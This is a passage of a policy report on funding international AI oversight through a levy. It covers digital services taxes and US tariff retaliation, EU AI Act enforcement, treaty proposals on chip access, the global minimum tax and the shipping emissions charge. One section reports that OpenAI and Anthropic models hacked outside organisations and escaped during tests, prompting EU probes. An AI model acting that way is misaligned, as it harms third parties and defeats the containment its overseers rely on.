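VAT applies at the same rate to a German and an American seller. A digital services tax (DST) often falls mainly on foreign firms, because it covers only certain kinds of business and only very large companies. Under the British rules, a marketplace with £450 million of revenue, all of it in Britain, owes nothing, while an American marketplace with revenue of £10 billion worldwide and £50 million in Britain owes £500,000.

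In *Tariffs by Another Name*, a paper for the Tax Foundation, Cole objects that two firms can provide the same service in the same market, yet one owes a digital services tax and the other does not because the two earn different amounts in other countries. Cole also thinks it perverse to tax online advertising but not offline advertising.

Cole also objects that DSTs ignore costs. A 2% tax on revenue takes 5% of the profit of a company with a 40% margin and 20% of the profit of one with a 10% margin. Britain softens this with an alternative calculation for services whose margin is below 2.5%, and companies can usually deduct the tax as an expense. But companies often can't credit a gross-revenue tax against their income tax at home, so they can pay tax twice on the same earnings.

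The tax can also build up along a supply chain, which Cole calls pyramiding. Suppose a British shop spends £1,000 on search adverts and £1,000 on marketplace fees, and both providers pass on the DST. The shop pays an extra £40 that it can't reclaim, whereas it gets back all £400 of the VAT on the same purchases. Some providers do pass on the tax. The government acknowledges in its review that some companies have changed their prices, and Google has added a 2% fee for adverts shown in Britain since 2020.

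The British government replies that the international rules are a century old and miss the value these companies get from British users. It describes the DST as a stopgap until countries agree on a global replacement, which they have so far failed to do. It says the thresholds spare companies with few British users from compliance costs disproportionate to their tax. EU diplomats argue more bluntly that the companies benefit enormously from the single market and pay too little tax, according to TechCentral.ie's *White House opposes proposed European tax on Big Tech*.

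The defence of the thresholds is only partly convincing. A threshold for British revenue alone would protect companies with few British users. The additional threshold of £500 million in worldwide revenue mostly exempts medium-sized companies, including British ones that earn nearly all their revenue in Britain.

HMRC data for 2023–24 show that 25 companies paid the UK's digital services tax, 18 of them American. Bloomberg Tax's *UK Digital Services Tax Mainly Hits US Companies, Data Shows* (2025) presented this as confirming the American complaint, while the British campaign group TaxWatch stressed that 28% of payers were based elsewhere. The non-American share rose again in 2025–26. These counts don't measure how much each company paid, and TaxWatch concedes that American groups may still pay a disproportionate share.

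### American retaliation up to the end of 2025

The main American weapon is Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the US Trade Representative (USTR) impose tariffs if it investigates a foreign practice and finds that it is unreasonable or discriminatory and burdens American commerce.

Trump's first administration investigated the digital services taxes of France, Britain, Italy, Spain, Austria, Turkey and India in 2019 and 2020, according to Skadden's *Trump Revives and Expands the Battle Over Digital Services Taxes* (2025). The US Trade Representative ruled against the French tax in December 2019 and against the other six in January 2021. The United States announced tariffs on goods from all seven countries, suspended them before collecting anything, and dropped them in late 2021, when the seven governments agreed to a transition while talks on a global replacement continued.

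In February 2025, Trump signed a memorandum that named France, Britain, Italy, Spain, Austria, Turkey and Canada and told officials to consider reopening the investigations (EY (2025)). A separate memorandum that month, on reciprocal tariffs, counted VAT as an unfair tax too, even though it treats domestic and foreign providers alike. No country seems to have changed its VAT as a result.

On 29 June 2025, Canada announced that it would rescind its 3% digital services tax, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. The tax applied retroactively from 2022, and the first payments were due on 30 June. India had already repealed its 2% levy on foreign online sellers in August 2024. Outlook India says this was widely seen as an attempt to reduce friction with Washington. India ended an older 6% levy on online adverts in April 2025.

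Argentina, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Liechtenstein and Switzerland had no DST, and by November 2025 they were also giving the United States written assurances that they would not introduce one, according to Mondaq's *If Countries Dish Out More DSTs, Section 899 Could Be Back*. Members of Congress threatened to revive Section 899, a "revenge tax" on investors from countries with DSTs, after French lawmakers proposed raising their DST from 3% to 15%. The French proposal was later cut to 6%, and the rate was still 3% in the summer of 2026.

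USTR has also threatened European companies that had nothing to do with the taxes. In a social media post, it named DHL, SAP, Capgemini and several others and noted that American law allows fees or restrictions on foreign services, according to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*. Such retaliation could matter more than tariffs for an AI levy, since the participating states' own AI companies would be obvious targets.

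### The 100% tariff threat

In April 2026 Trump said the United States would "probably put a big tariff on the U.K." unless it dropped its digital services tax (DST). The US-UK trade deal of May 2025 had left the tax unchanged (Baker Botts, *Trump Tariff Tracker*, 2026). In mid-June he threatened a 100% tariff on French wine and champagne (冯, *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？*, 2026). On 26 June he extended the threat to all goods from any country that imposed a DST on American companies. The tariff would take effect immediately and override any trade agreement (CBS News, *Trump vows immediate 100% tariff if countries levy digital services tax*).

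Nobody seems to have paid such a tariff by early December. Britain and France still had their taxes, and President Macron said France would not back down.

Trump's legal position is weaker than the threat suggests. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs he had imposed under emergency powers. Section 301 remains available, but Hunton's *USTR's New Proposed Section 301 Tariffs Effectively Recreate IEEPA Tariffs* explains that it requires an investigation, findings, public comments and a hearing. Those steps would make it hard to impose a 100% tariff immediately.

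In July Trump announced an investigation of the EU under Section 301, this time over fines on American technology companies (CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*). It had apparently not begun by 28 November, when the Townhall column *Despite Midterm Sweep, Trump Can Fulfill His Day One Promise to Americans* (2026) urged him to open it formally.

The United States has imposed its tariffs on other grounds. Since 24 July, goods from 60 trading partners have faced duties of 10 to 12.5% because, in USTR's view, those partners do too little to keep out products of forced labour (Mondaq's *New Forced Labor Tariffs Imposed On 60 U.S. Trading Partners*). Britain, which kept its DST, has the same 10% rate as India and Canada, which gave theirs up. In November USTR proposed further tariffs over excess manufacturing capacity. The rate would be 15% for the EU, including ordinary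 duties, and 25% for India, or 17% if India and the United States reach a trade deal. Public hearings are due in January 2027.

India repealed its digital services tax but did not get a lower tariff than the countries that kept theirs. The repeal may have prevented something worse, and it kept trade talks going, but a government considering an AI levy would notice that India gained little.

Brazil is the closest example of a country facing tariffs over its digital policy. USTR's *Section 301 Investigations* lists a case covering Brazil's rules on digital trade and electronic payments, along with ethanol, deforestation and several other complaints. The case has already led to tariffs, which USTR proposed changing in November because it considered Brazil's reforms insufficient, according to Braumiller Group's *Proposed Section 301 Tariffs May Affect 15 Economies* (2026). Because the case combines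 so many complaints, nobody can say how much of the tariff is due to the digital ones.

### The EU's new proposal

On 21 November António Costa, who chairs the meetings of EU leaders, proposed an EU-wide digital services tax to help pay for the next seven-year budget. It would take 3% of revenue from online advertising, digital intermediation and user data. Companies would owe it if they had worldwide revenue above €750 million and at least €50 million of digital revenue in the EU, according to The Standard's *EU proposes tax on Big Tech to boost budget*. It could raise about €5 billion a year. An AI company that relied on subscriptions would probably owe nothing, but one that sold adverts in its chatbot might.

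The US State Department immediately rejected the idea of an EU digital tax. France, Italy, Spain and Denmark support such taxes, but Sweden, Malta, the Netherlands and Ireland are reluctant, and a new EU tax needs every member state's consent. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said after a summit that the tax had "broad support" (The Brussels Times' *EU budget talks eye digital tax amid Ukraine aid and tough cuts*). But the summit ended without a budget, and Ireland's prime minister, Micheál Martin, said he strongly opposed the tax. Leaders will try again on 17 and 18 December, according to AP's *A Ukraine loan is in limbo after EU budget talks stall*.

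### Collecting an AI levy from a few American companies

The British digital services tax shows that a tax office can collect a percentage of sales from a few dozen large foreign companies, at low cost and with little sign of avoidance. There are even fewer leading AI developers, and most of them already account for VAT on their European subscriptions, so they know where their consumers live. Participating states could share the work as in the one-stop VAT system. A developer would register with one state, file one return and pay once, and the money could go straight to the common fund.

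Sharing a collection system matters more at the low rates an oversight levy needs. If AI companies sold £5 billion of services a year in Britain, a 0.1% levy would raise £5 million a year, less than HMRC spent on setting up the digital services tax. Thirty states using one system would share the setup cost.

Sales to businesses need a different source of information, because the customer usually reports the VAT on them. The levy could use the customer's VAT return. The manufacturer that reports its purchases from Birch would report the levy on the same return, but could not deduct it.

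That would bring back some of the pyramiding that Cole criticises, though very little at a low rate. If a service passed through three companies and each paid 0.1% on the full price, the tax would total about 0.3%. At the 10% rate in the token tax proposals, it would total more than 30%, and participating states would need something like VAT's system of credits.

Whether the levy is even-handed depends partly on how it is drafted. Participating states could drop the worldwide revenue test and use a single threshold for sales in their territory, set low enough to include their own developers. Mistral would then pay the same percentage in France as OpenAI. They could avoid taxing categories of business in which they have no companies of their own. They could also send all the money to the oversight body rather than to national budgets. Townhall's columnist effectively quoted a French minister's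 reported remark that a Google antitrust fine was "a new revenue stream".

Careful drafting won't end the dispute. Most of the money would still come from American companies, since they sell most of the AI, and a practice can be "unreasonable" under Section 301 without being discriminatory. The February 2025 complaint about VAT suggests that neutrality offers only limited protection against a government looking for a reason to object. Neutrality should count for more with undecided states, and with any WTO panel that heard a case. The levy would also be harder to attack if Congress passed a similar tax, such as Casar's charge on AI revenue.

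A small country would still have little reason to collect the levy alone. Suppose it exports $1 billion of goods a year to the United States and would raise $12 million from foreign AI companies, as much as Kenya gets from its digital taxes. A retaliatory US tariff of one percentage point would add about $10 million in duty on those exports, and a 10-point tariff would add $100 million, though American buyers would bear some of it. The country would be taking that risk for money that goes to an international body, so it would want the EU or another large market to start collecting first.

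## Market access and certification: the EU AI Act and treaty proposals

A foreign developer can ignore a tax demand more easily than it can ignore a government with the power to take its product off the market. The EU has had that power over AI models since August 2026, under its AI Act. The Act does not charge developers for training, but its safety and transparency rules make access to a large market depend on what developers do elsewhere. Some researchers have proposed treaties that would go much further, imposing import bans and cutting off chips to countries that stay out.

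### Developers outside the EU

Article 2 of the Act covers any company that places a general-purpose model, the kind behind chatbots and coding tools, on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A Californian company that trains its model in Abu Dhabi has the same duties in Europe as a French company that trains in Paris.

CBAM makes the importer responsible for a foreign producer's emissions. The AI Act has no equivalent for models. As the law firm Freshfields points out, the Act's duties on importers and distributors apply only to AI systems, the products built on models. The Commission therefore has to deal with the developer. Developers outside the EU generally have to appoint an authorised representative there, a role that Mondaq's *A Practical Guide to the Extraterritorial Reach of the AI Act* calls crucial.

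All providers of general-purpose models must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content they used for training. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act identifies mainly by whether training used more than 10^25 FLOP, must also assess and reduce the models' risks, report serious incidents, and notify the Commission when they know they are developing such a model.

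An AI levy could copy the EU AI Act's duty to notify the Commission, which would give inspectors the early warning that a token tax lacks. But a developer with no plans to sell in Europe has no reason to notify.

### Copyright and training done elsewhere

The Act comes closest to addressing compute havens in a recital on copyright. Under Recital 106, a provider that sells in the EU should respect EU copyright rules "regardless of the jurisdiction" where it copied the material for training, so that no provider gains an advantage in the EU market by applying lower copyright standards.

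Suppose Alder, the developer from the earlier examples, trains on newspaper archives in a country where this is legal without permission, and a German publisher has opted out under EU law. If Alder then sells the model in Germany, under the recital it should have a policy that respects the opt-out. Similarly, the argument for a border charge on compute is that Alder may train wherever it likes but should gain no advantage over a developer that paid the levy.

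Lawyers dispute how far Recital 106 of the EU AI Act reaches. Copyright law is territorial, so copying done in Texas normally falls under American law, and a recital explains an EU law without creating duties. MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025) treats the recital as central to the dispute. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality* notes that the recital's wording on conduct abroad refers to AI providers' copyright policy, not to their training summary. A levy law could avoid the same dispute by putting the rule in a binding article and charging the sale in Europe instead of the training abroad.

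### Powers since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing, require a provider to reduce risks, and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). These powers apply wherever a company is headquartered, and the Commission can fine a company solely for refusing a request for information, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

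Under Article 93, the Commission can also ask a provider to restrict sales of a model, withdraw it or recall it. Before it does so, its AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider then offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter.

If Alder's worldwide turnover were $5 billion a year, its maximum fine would be $150 million, or 7.5 times the $20 million levy on its $1 billion training run. Alder could not reduce the fine by booking its European sales in another country, because the calculation uses worldwide turnover. An authority collecting a levy could follow the same sequence, starting with a request for information and using a ban only as a last resort.

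The Commission could not use its present powers for this, because they cover only obligations under the AI Act. The EU already charges some foreign companies for their supervision. Under the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, the largest platforms owe an annual fee capped at 0.05% of their worldwide net income. A cap based on income would exempt AI developers that make losses, so an AI version would need to be based on revenue or compute.

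### The first use of the powers

In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission describes technical discussions with providers as its first tool of choice and says they will continue as before.

In July OpenAI revealed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Anthropic then disclosed that its model Claude had attacked three organisations while being tested. In October the AI Office sent both companies formal requests about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Their replies arrived on 24 November, and neither company had received a penalty by early December (KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*). The Commission plans to open formal proceedings as early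 as this month, though it may wait until January, according to people quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*.

The companies may have a defence, because the Act exempts some research done before a model goes on sale. A Commission official told Punto Informatico that the rules do not apply during testing, but that they do apply if a model escapes from the test and affects the EU market. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover even models that a company never releases.

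The same question would arise for a levy on models that developers keep for themselves. Token taxes miss these models, and a border charge covers them only partly. If Andrš is right, a state can regulate such a model because its owner also does business there. Under the official's narrower reading, the state can act only after an accident, so it would have no basis for collecting a levy before then.

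It is also unclear how much the new powers have improved access for inspectors. In May, when access was still voluntary, OpenAI offered the Commission its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, but four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos, its most powerful model, had produced no agreement (The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*). Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos. The EU had access to Mythos by 10 September (Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later*, 2026). The power to demand access may have helped, but the timing alone does not prove it.

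### Models that came late or never

Developers can respond to market rules by delaying or withholding releases. In *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026), the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, examined 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It found that 11% reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, and the figure for Britain was 7%. Meta held back the most, delaying or withholding about 26% of its releases in the EU.

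The study tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases across the two markets to regulation, mainly data-protection law and especially its rules on training with personal data. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything. But the Act's rules on general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the data, and the Commission could not yet impose fines, so the study does not test the new powers.

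The most capable models almost always arrived on time. EU users waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus while it was the highest-ranked model, though European developers could build on it from day one. In the first five months of 2026, no publicly released model was late in either market.

Nearly nine in ten releases reached the EU on schedule, even though data-protection rules can require a company to change how it trains or what a product does. That record is fairly reassuring for a levy. A charge of 0.2% of sales would require neither change, so it would give a developer much less reason to leave.

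### Certifying states

The most detailed proposal for a worldwide system based on market access comes from Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. They want to stop developers from moving to countries with weak safety rules, and they would do it by certifying states instead of companies. The plan has six steps:

1. States with advanced AI industries set up regulators at home and help other countries to do the same.
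2. A group of states founds an International AI Organization (IAIO), which writes minimum standards together with national regulators.
3. The IAIO certifies each state that has put the standards into law and can enforce them.
4. Members ban the import or sale of AI products if any part of the supply chain runs through an uncertified state.
5. Members stop exporting AI chips and other inputs to uncertified states.
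6. After a transition period, a state keeps its certificate only if its own law contains both trade restrictions.

The last step addresses a common weakness of treaties. A country that punishes a rule-breaker loses trade and goodwill, so each member waits for another to act. Under the IAIO, a member that kept trading with an uncertified state would risk its own certificate, so members could avoid enforcing the rules only by acting together. Trager and colleagues accept that the stronger version would be harder to launch. If a very large market left, others might follow, and the system could fall back to the weaker version or collapse.

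National regulators would inspect the companies, and the IAIO would inspect the regulators. This would limit how many foreigners see a developer's secrets. A small state could ask the IAIO to monitor companies on its behalf, and its own courts would impose the penalties. An AI levy could divide the work in the same way, with national tax offices collecting it and an international body checking that they do so properly.

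One version of the standards would require licences for developers, large training runs and data centres with more than, say, 1,000 advanced chips. Data-centre operators would have to account for every advanced chip they buy, report customers that train the most advanced models and refuse those without a licence.

### Aviation, shipping and finance

Trager and colleagues borrow the design from existing organisations. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each state supervises its airlines, but it cannot ground planes, as national authorities can. If the US Federal Aviation Administration finds that a country's oversight falls short of ICAO standards, it can bar that country's airlines from operating in the United States, however good an individual airline may be. China recognises foreign pilots' licences only if they meet ICAO's minimum standards,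 and the EU has a similar rule.

Shipping has a comparable system. The International Maritime Organization audits states, and ports can detain ships from countries that fall short or refuse them entry.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Its assessors check whether a country's laws meet those standards and use eleven expected outcomes to judge how well the laws work. FATF puts countries with weak controls on a "grey" or "black" list, and foreign banks then become more wary of doing business with them.

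ICAO and the FATF have good records on the available measures. Civil aviation had 41 accidents in 1944, the year of ICAO's founding convention, and 23 in 2019, even though passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. Better aircraft must explain part of that improvement. The share of countries complying with the FATF's recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% by 2022, but Trager and colleagues concede that it is hard to measure whether money laundering fell.

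Aviation is an imperfect precedent for AI because officials can stop a plane when it lands, while a model can cross a border as a file. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that controlling software will need new methods, and that the great powers share an interest in safe air travel but have partly conflicting interests in AI. The FATF is a better guide for a levy. It deals with money, which also crosses borders electronically, and the countries it lists mostly face more checks, not a complete ban.

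### Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) relies only on restricting access to chips. It models its proposed agreement on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), whose members may not export nuclear material to states that lack safeguards approved by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Members of the AI agreement would likewise refuse large quantities of the most advanced chips to states that did not meet an international AI agency's safety standards.

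Belfield would build it in four phases. Chip companies would first record each advanced chip and its owner in a registry. Reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to start. Sellers would then keep a record of who is responsible for each chip, with random audits. Later chips would carry security features, for example to confirm their location. Members would withhold chips from countries outside the system only in the fourth phase.

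Belfield uses the term "compute haven" for a state that attracts developers by staying out of an agreement, and asks why chip-producing countries would supply a place that undercut their own rules and industries. Those countries could refuse because supply is concentrated. Many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, whereas each sensitive nuclear product has between six and 59 manufacturers. A haven's existing chips also wouldn't stay competitive for long.

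Belfield notes that countries without chips may resent the divide, as many resent the NPT, and that Gulf states in particular might object. China might see the agreement as hostile, although it would offer China a way to get chips that US export rules now deny it. Belfield also thought there was little smuggling, but Epoch AI's later estimates for China cast doubt on that.

### A treaty that denies chips to non-members

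Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), propose the harshest terms for outsiders. They believe that a superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and put every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s under international monitoring.

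Under the draft, only members may own or operate AI chips that could contribute to superintelligence. Members would refuse nearly all sales of AI chips and chip-making equipment to non-members, and would need permission to sell them other advanced chips. If sanctions and similar measures failed, a member could sabotage or destroy a data centre in any country, member or not, on credible evidence that it was being used to develop superintelligence. To leave, a member would have to give a year's notice and surrender its large chip clusters or make them unusable.

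Under the draft treaty, governments would fund the inspectors through fixed contributions, on a scale derived from the UN's budget scale, rather than through an AI levy. If the agency cost $500 million a year and a country's share were 5%, it would owe $25 million wherever its developers trained their models. The drawback is that governments may pay late or not at all, as the UN has often found. A levy that companies paid straight into a common fund would depend less on yearly budget votes.

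### What would be out of proportion for a levy

All three proposals are meant to prevent disasters, and their penalties make sense only on that scale. A levy could reuse much of the machinery without the penalties:

| Provision | Use for an AI levy |
|---|---|
| Data-centre records of chips and customers | Needed to calculate a levy on compute |
| Chip registry | Shows where untaxed compute might be |
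| Certificates for states | Could exempt developers there from the border charge |
| Import ban on products that contain outside AI | Out of proportion |
| Refusal to sell chips | Out of proportion, except to an operator that will not pay |
| Sabotage, military action or forced removal of chips | Unjustifiable for a debt |

The import ban is out of proportion to the levy it would protect. A foreign accounting program that relied on AI from Birch, the developer outside the participating states, would owe about 0.02% of its price under the low border charge calculated earlier, so blocking $1 million of sales would protect $200 of levy.

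The size thresholds would also have to rise, because inspecting a small cluster makes sense if it might be part of a secret weapon, but not to collect a levy. Sixteen H100s, rented at $2.40 an hour for 70% of the year, earn about $235,000, and a 0.1% levy on that is $235.

Trade law supports the same conclusion. Trager and colleagues expect the restrictions they propose to survive a challenge at the WTO, which would consider how important the goal is, how much the measure contributes to it, how much it restricts trade, and whether a milder alternative is reasonably available. They rely on the protection of life and on exceptions for national security. A ban imposed over unpaid money would probably fail this test, because a border charge is a milder alternative and collects the money directly.

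Certifying whole states can also penalize developers that have paid the levy. If a state has no safety inspectors, every model trained there is suspect. But Alder could pay the levy in full while training in a haven whose government refuses to join, and a ban on the whole country would still shut it out. Participating states could instead exempt developers in certified states from the border charge and let everyone else prove payment individually.

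### The strength of the threat

The threat of losing market access can give a company a very strong reason to pay a levy. Alder sells $3 billion of services in the participating states. If serving those customers costs half of that, leaving would cost Alder $1.5 billion in profit, 75 times the full $20 million levy. At the same margin, paying would be worthwhile for any sales above $40 million.

The EU has 450 million people, and OpenAI and Anthropic count on European revenue to help pay for training and data centres. The Decoder's *EU seeks AI independence as Austria proposes luring Anthropic to Europe* still describes Europe's leverage as only modest. That may be right for demands that would cost developers a great deal or anger Washington, but a levy of a fraction of a percent is a much smaller demand.

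Governments would find the threat harder to carry out, because it also hurts their own citizens. Suppose the best remaining model were worth 10% less to Alder's customers. Blocking Alder would then cost them about $300 million, fifteen times the levy at stake. Some customers would switch to running Chinese open-weight models on their own chips, an alternative to American providers that the AI investor Xiaoyin Qu already suggests. No token tax would be collected on those models either, so the ban could shrink the levy's base.

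In June 2026 the US government barred non-US citizens from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdrew both models worldwide. Researchers quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* called it a wake-up call. Some wanted Europe to build its own models, though one said that France's Mistral had "fallen far behind". Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete and should secure access through contracts, investment in data centres and credible trade threats. After losing access this way, a European government would be reluctant to block a leading model over unpaid tax. Fines, or collecting the tax through customers' own returns, would do it much less harm.

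The June order also shows that the EU does not control its own supply. Filippo Lancieri, Laura Edelson and Stefan Bechtold argue in *AI Regulation: Competition, Arbitrage & Regulatory Capture* that neither the EU nor the United States can fully set the rules for others. Governments use regulation to compete, and companies can exploit differences in the rules by moving to more lenient places. If each government insists on its own rules, the market splits. They expect these pressures to push countries with similar interests to form clubs.

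American developers want European customers, but Washington has authority over those developers and most of the chips. It could therefore respond to a European levy by restricting Europe's access to the models, a stronger measure than a tariff on goods such as wine. Bloomberg expects the planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic to raise tensions, since President Trump already accuses the EU of using its technology laws against American companies. A levy would fall mostly on the same companies.

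## The global minimum tax and the shipping carbon charge without the United States

The United States has already fought two international charges that could reach companies from countries that never joined: a 15% minimum tax on the profits of large multinationals and a charge on greenhouse gases from ships. Staying out of either would have done little to protect American companies, so Washington tried to change or stop the charges. In January 2026 it won an exemption for American companies from the parts of the minimum tax that apply across borders. The shipping charge missed planned adoption dates in October 2025 and December 2026.

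### Who collects the minimum tax

In 2021 more than 135 countries agreed that a multinational with revenue above €750 million should pay at least 15% tax on its profits in every country where it operates. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, ran the talks and calls the tax Pillar Two. No country has to adopt it, but more than 60 had done so by August 2026, according to GGI's *Cross-border Tax Planning After OECD Pillar Two* (2026).

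The order in which countries may collect the tax gives them a reason to adopt it. Suppose a group with its parent company in Canada books $100 million of profit in a haven and pays $5 million in tax there. That is $10 million short of the 15% minimum.

1. The haven can collect the $10 million itself, through a domestic top-up tax.
2. If it doesn't, Canada can collect the money from the parent company, under the "income inclusion rule".
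3. If Canada doesn't either, any other country that has adopted the "undertaxed profits rule" and hosts a subsidiary of the group can collect a share.

Holland & Knight (2026) describe the undertaxed profits rule as a backstop. Countries divide the tax according to their shares of the group's employees and physical property, weighted equally. If only Germany and Japan were collecting a $10 million tax, and Germany had three-quarters of the employees and half of the property, Germany would collect $6.25 million (62.5%) and Japan $3.75 million.

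The group pays $15 million in every case, so a haven that keeps its 5% rate attracts no companies with it and gives up $10 million in tax. Some havens now collect the difference themselves through top-up taxes. Ireland, long a low-tax base for American companies, expects its top-up tax to raise €5 billion next year and €3 billion a year over the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026). Israel's finance ministry told a parliamentary committee that tax left uncollected in Israel would go to other countries, according to the Israeli newspaper Globes. The UAE, which had no general corporate tax until 2023, introduced a 15% top-up tax for large multinationals in 2025. The backstop may therefore work even if it collects very little itself.

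The minimum tax lets a group exempt part of its profit in proportion to its payroll and physical property in a country, which would matter a great deal for data centres. The exempt amount will fall to 5% of each in the long run. Suppose a data centre in a haven has $3 billion of chips and buildings, earns $250 million of profit and pays 5% tax. At the long-run rate, the exemption removes $150 million of profit, so the top-up applies to the remaining $100 million and comes to $10 million instead of $25 million. The exemption makes sense for a tax on profits that companies move on paper, but an AI levy that copied it would exempt much of the activity it was meant to charge.

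### The threat of a retaliatory tax

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump withdrew the United States from the OECD agreement. His administration objected above all to the undertaxed profits rule. Suppose an American group pays 10% tax on $1 billion of profit made in the United States, because it claims large research credits. Under the rule, countries such as Germany and Japan could collect the $50 million needed to reach the 15% minimum from the group's subsidiaries there, even though Congress had chosen to tax that profit lightly. The OECD saw this pressure on low-tax countries as the purpose of the rule, while Washington called it an extraterritorial tax.

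In May 2025 the House of Representatives put Section 899 in its main tax bill. This "revenge tax" targeted investors from countries with an undertaxed profits rule, among others. A month later the G7 countries agreed in principle to exempt American groups, and Congress dropped the section at the administration's request, according to Mondaq's *The Side-by-side Package And The Global Minimum Tax* (2026).

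The wider OECD forum took another six months to agree. Some countries objected, and at one point the German chancellor declared the project dead, as the tax adviser Tim Sarson recalls in *Global minimum tax holds despite Trump's exemption* (2026). On 5 January 2026 all 147 members accepted a "side-by-side" package.

### What the exemption covers

From 2026, a group with an American parent can opt out of both the parent-country rule and the backstop. It still owes domestic top-up taxes in the countries that have them and must comply with the full rules for 2024 and 2025.

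Other countries can apply for the same treatment. To qualify, they need a corporate tax rate of at least 20%, a domestic minimum tax of at least 15% and a tax on their companies' foreign profits, according to Mondaq's *The New Pillar Two Framework* (2026). In January, only the United States qualified.

FACT Coalition, an American group that campaigns against tax avoidance, points out that the exemption matters only where the United States taxes its companies too lightly. If American law already took 15% in every country, there would be nothing left to top up. In *Financier Worldwide Indepth Features Global Tax 2026*, the tax lawyers Clark Armitage and Jose Perez put the American rate on foreign income close to that, at about 14%.

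Averaging makes a bigger difference than the rate. The OECD rules apply the minimum to each country separately, while the American tax mostly applies to foreign profits as a whole. Suppose an American group earns $100 million in a haven, taxed at 5%, and $100 million in Germany, taxed at 25%. It has paid $30 million on $200 million, an average of 15%, so it owes nothing more in the United States. Under the OECD rules it would owe another $10 million on the haven profit.

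### Whether the backstop survives

The backstop no longer pressures a haven to tax American groups. If the haven in this example dropped its domestic top-up tax, the American group would keep the $10 million and no other country could collect it. Havens could then start competing on tax rates again for the companies they most want to attract.

Sarson listed this as one of four ways the tax could have collapsed. The others were that major backers would leave, that other large economies would demand their own exemptions, and that loose rules on tax incentives would make the 15% minimum meaningless. In January Sarson thought the OECD had avoided or reduced each danger for the time being. For example, other large economies have little room to negotiate an exemption unless they already have a minimum tax like the American one.

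*US’ Global Minimum Tax Carveout Is an Illusion of Sovereignty*, a Bloomberg Government commentary, is more pessimistic. It predicts that European companies will carry the whole administrative burden for little extra revenue, and warns that the project could fragment if countries abandon their top-up taxes or design exemptions to suit themselves. Zorka Milin, co-director of the FACT Coalition, says in the International Bar Association's *Unpicking Pillar Two* that the package "simultaneously waters down and preserves" the tax.

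Nobody can yet say who is right, because groups generally have 15 months after the end of a year to file their returns, and those for 2026 are not due until early 2028. Ireland's long-term forecast of €3 billion a year suggests that its government means to keep collecting, and much of the country's corporate tax comes from American companies.

The exemption also gives companies a reason to move from countries that adopted the tax to the United States, which refused it. Mondaq's *OECD Pillar Two Side-by-Side System And New Safe Harbors* (2026) raises the possibility that some foreign groups will move their parent company there, and Armitage and Perez say the deal "allows and perhaps encourages" companies to locate in the United States.

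### The charge on ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, approved a draft of its Net-Zero Framework in April 2025, with 63 states in favour. The framework would amend MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships. It would apply to ocean-going ships above 5,000 gross tonnes, which produce more than 85% of shipping's emissions, according to PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026).

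Under the draft, each ship would have to reduce the greenhouse gases released per unit of energy in its fuel, and the targets would tighten every year. In 2028, the planned first year, a basic target was to be 4% below the 2008 average and a stricter one 17% below it. Owners would pay $380 for each tonne of emissions above the basic target and $100 for each tonne between the two targets.

Suppose a ship burns fuel as dirty as the 2008 average and emits 40,000 tonnes in a year. The 4% above the basic target is 1,600 tonnes and costs $608,000. The next 13%, down to the stricter target, is 5,200 tonnes and costs $520,000. The owner pays $1.128 million, or about $28 for each tonne the ship emits. This average is well below the two rates of $380 and $100 a tonne because they apply to only 17% of the emissions.

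The money would go into a fund run by the IMO. It would reward low-emission ships and help countries vulnerable to climate change with the transition, according to Arab News' *UN maritime agency delays adopting plan to decarbonize ships* (2026).

### Enforcement in port

Shipowners can register a ship in almost any country, so if a charge applied only to ships registered in member states, most owners would soon register their ships elsewhere. MARPOL already addresses this by requiring its members to apply its rules to non-members' ships as necessary to give them "no more favourable treatment". A non-member's ship that calls at Rotterdam has to meet the same standards as a Dutch one, and the port can detain it if it doesn't.

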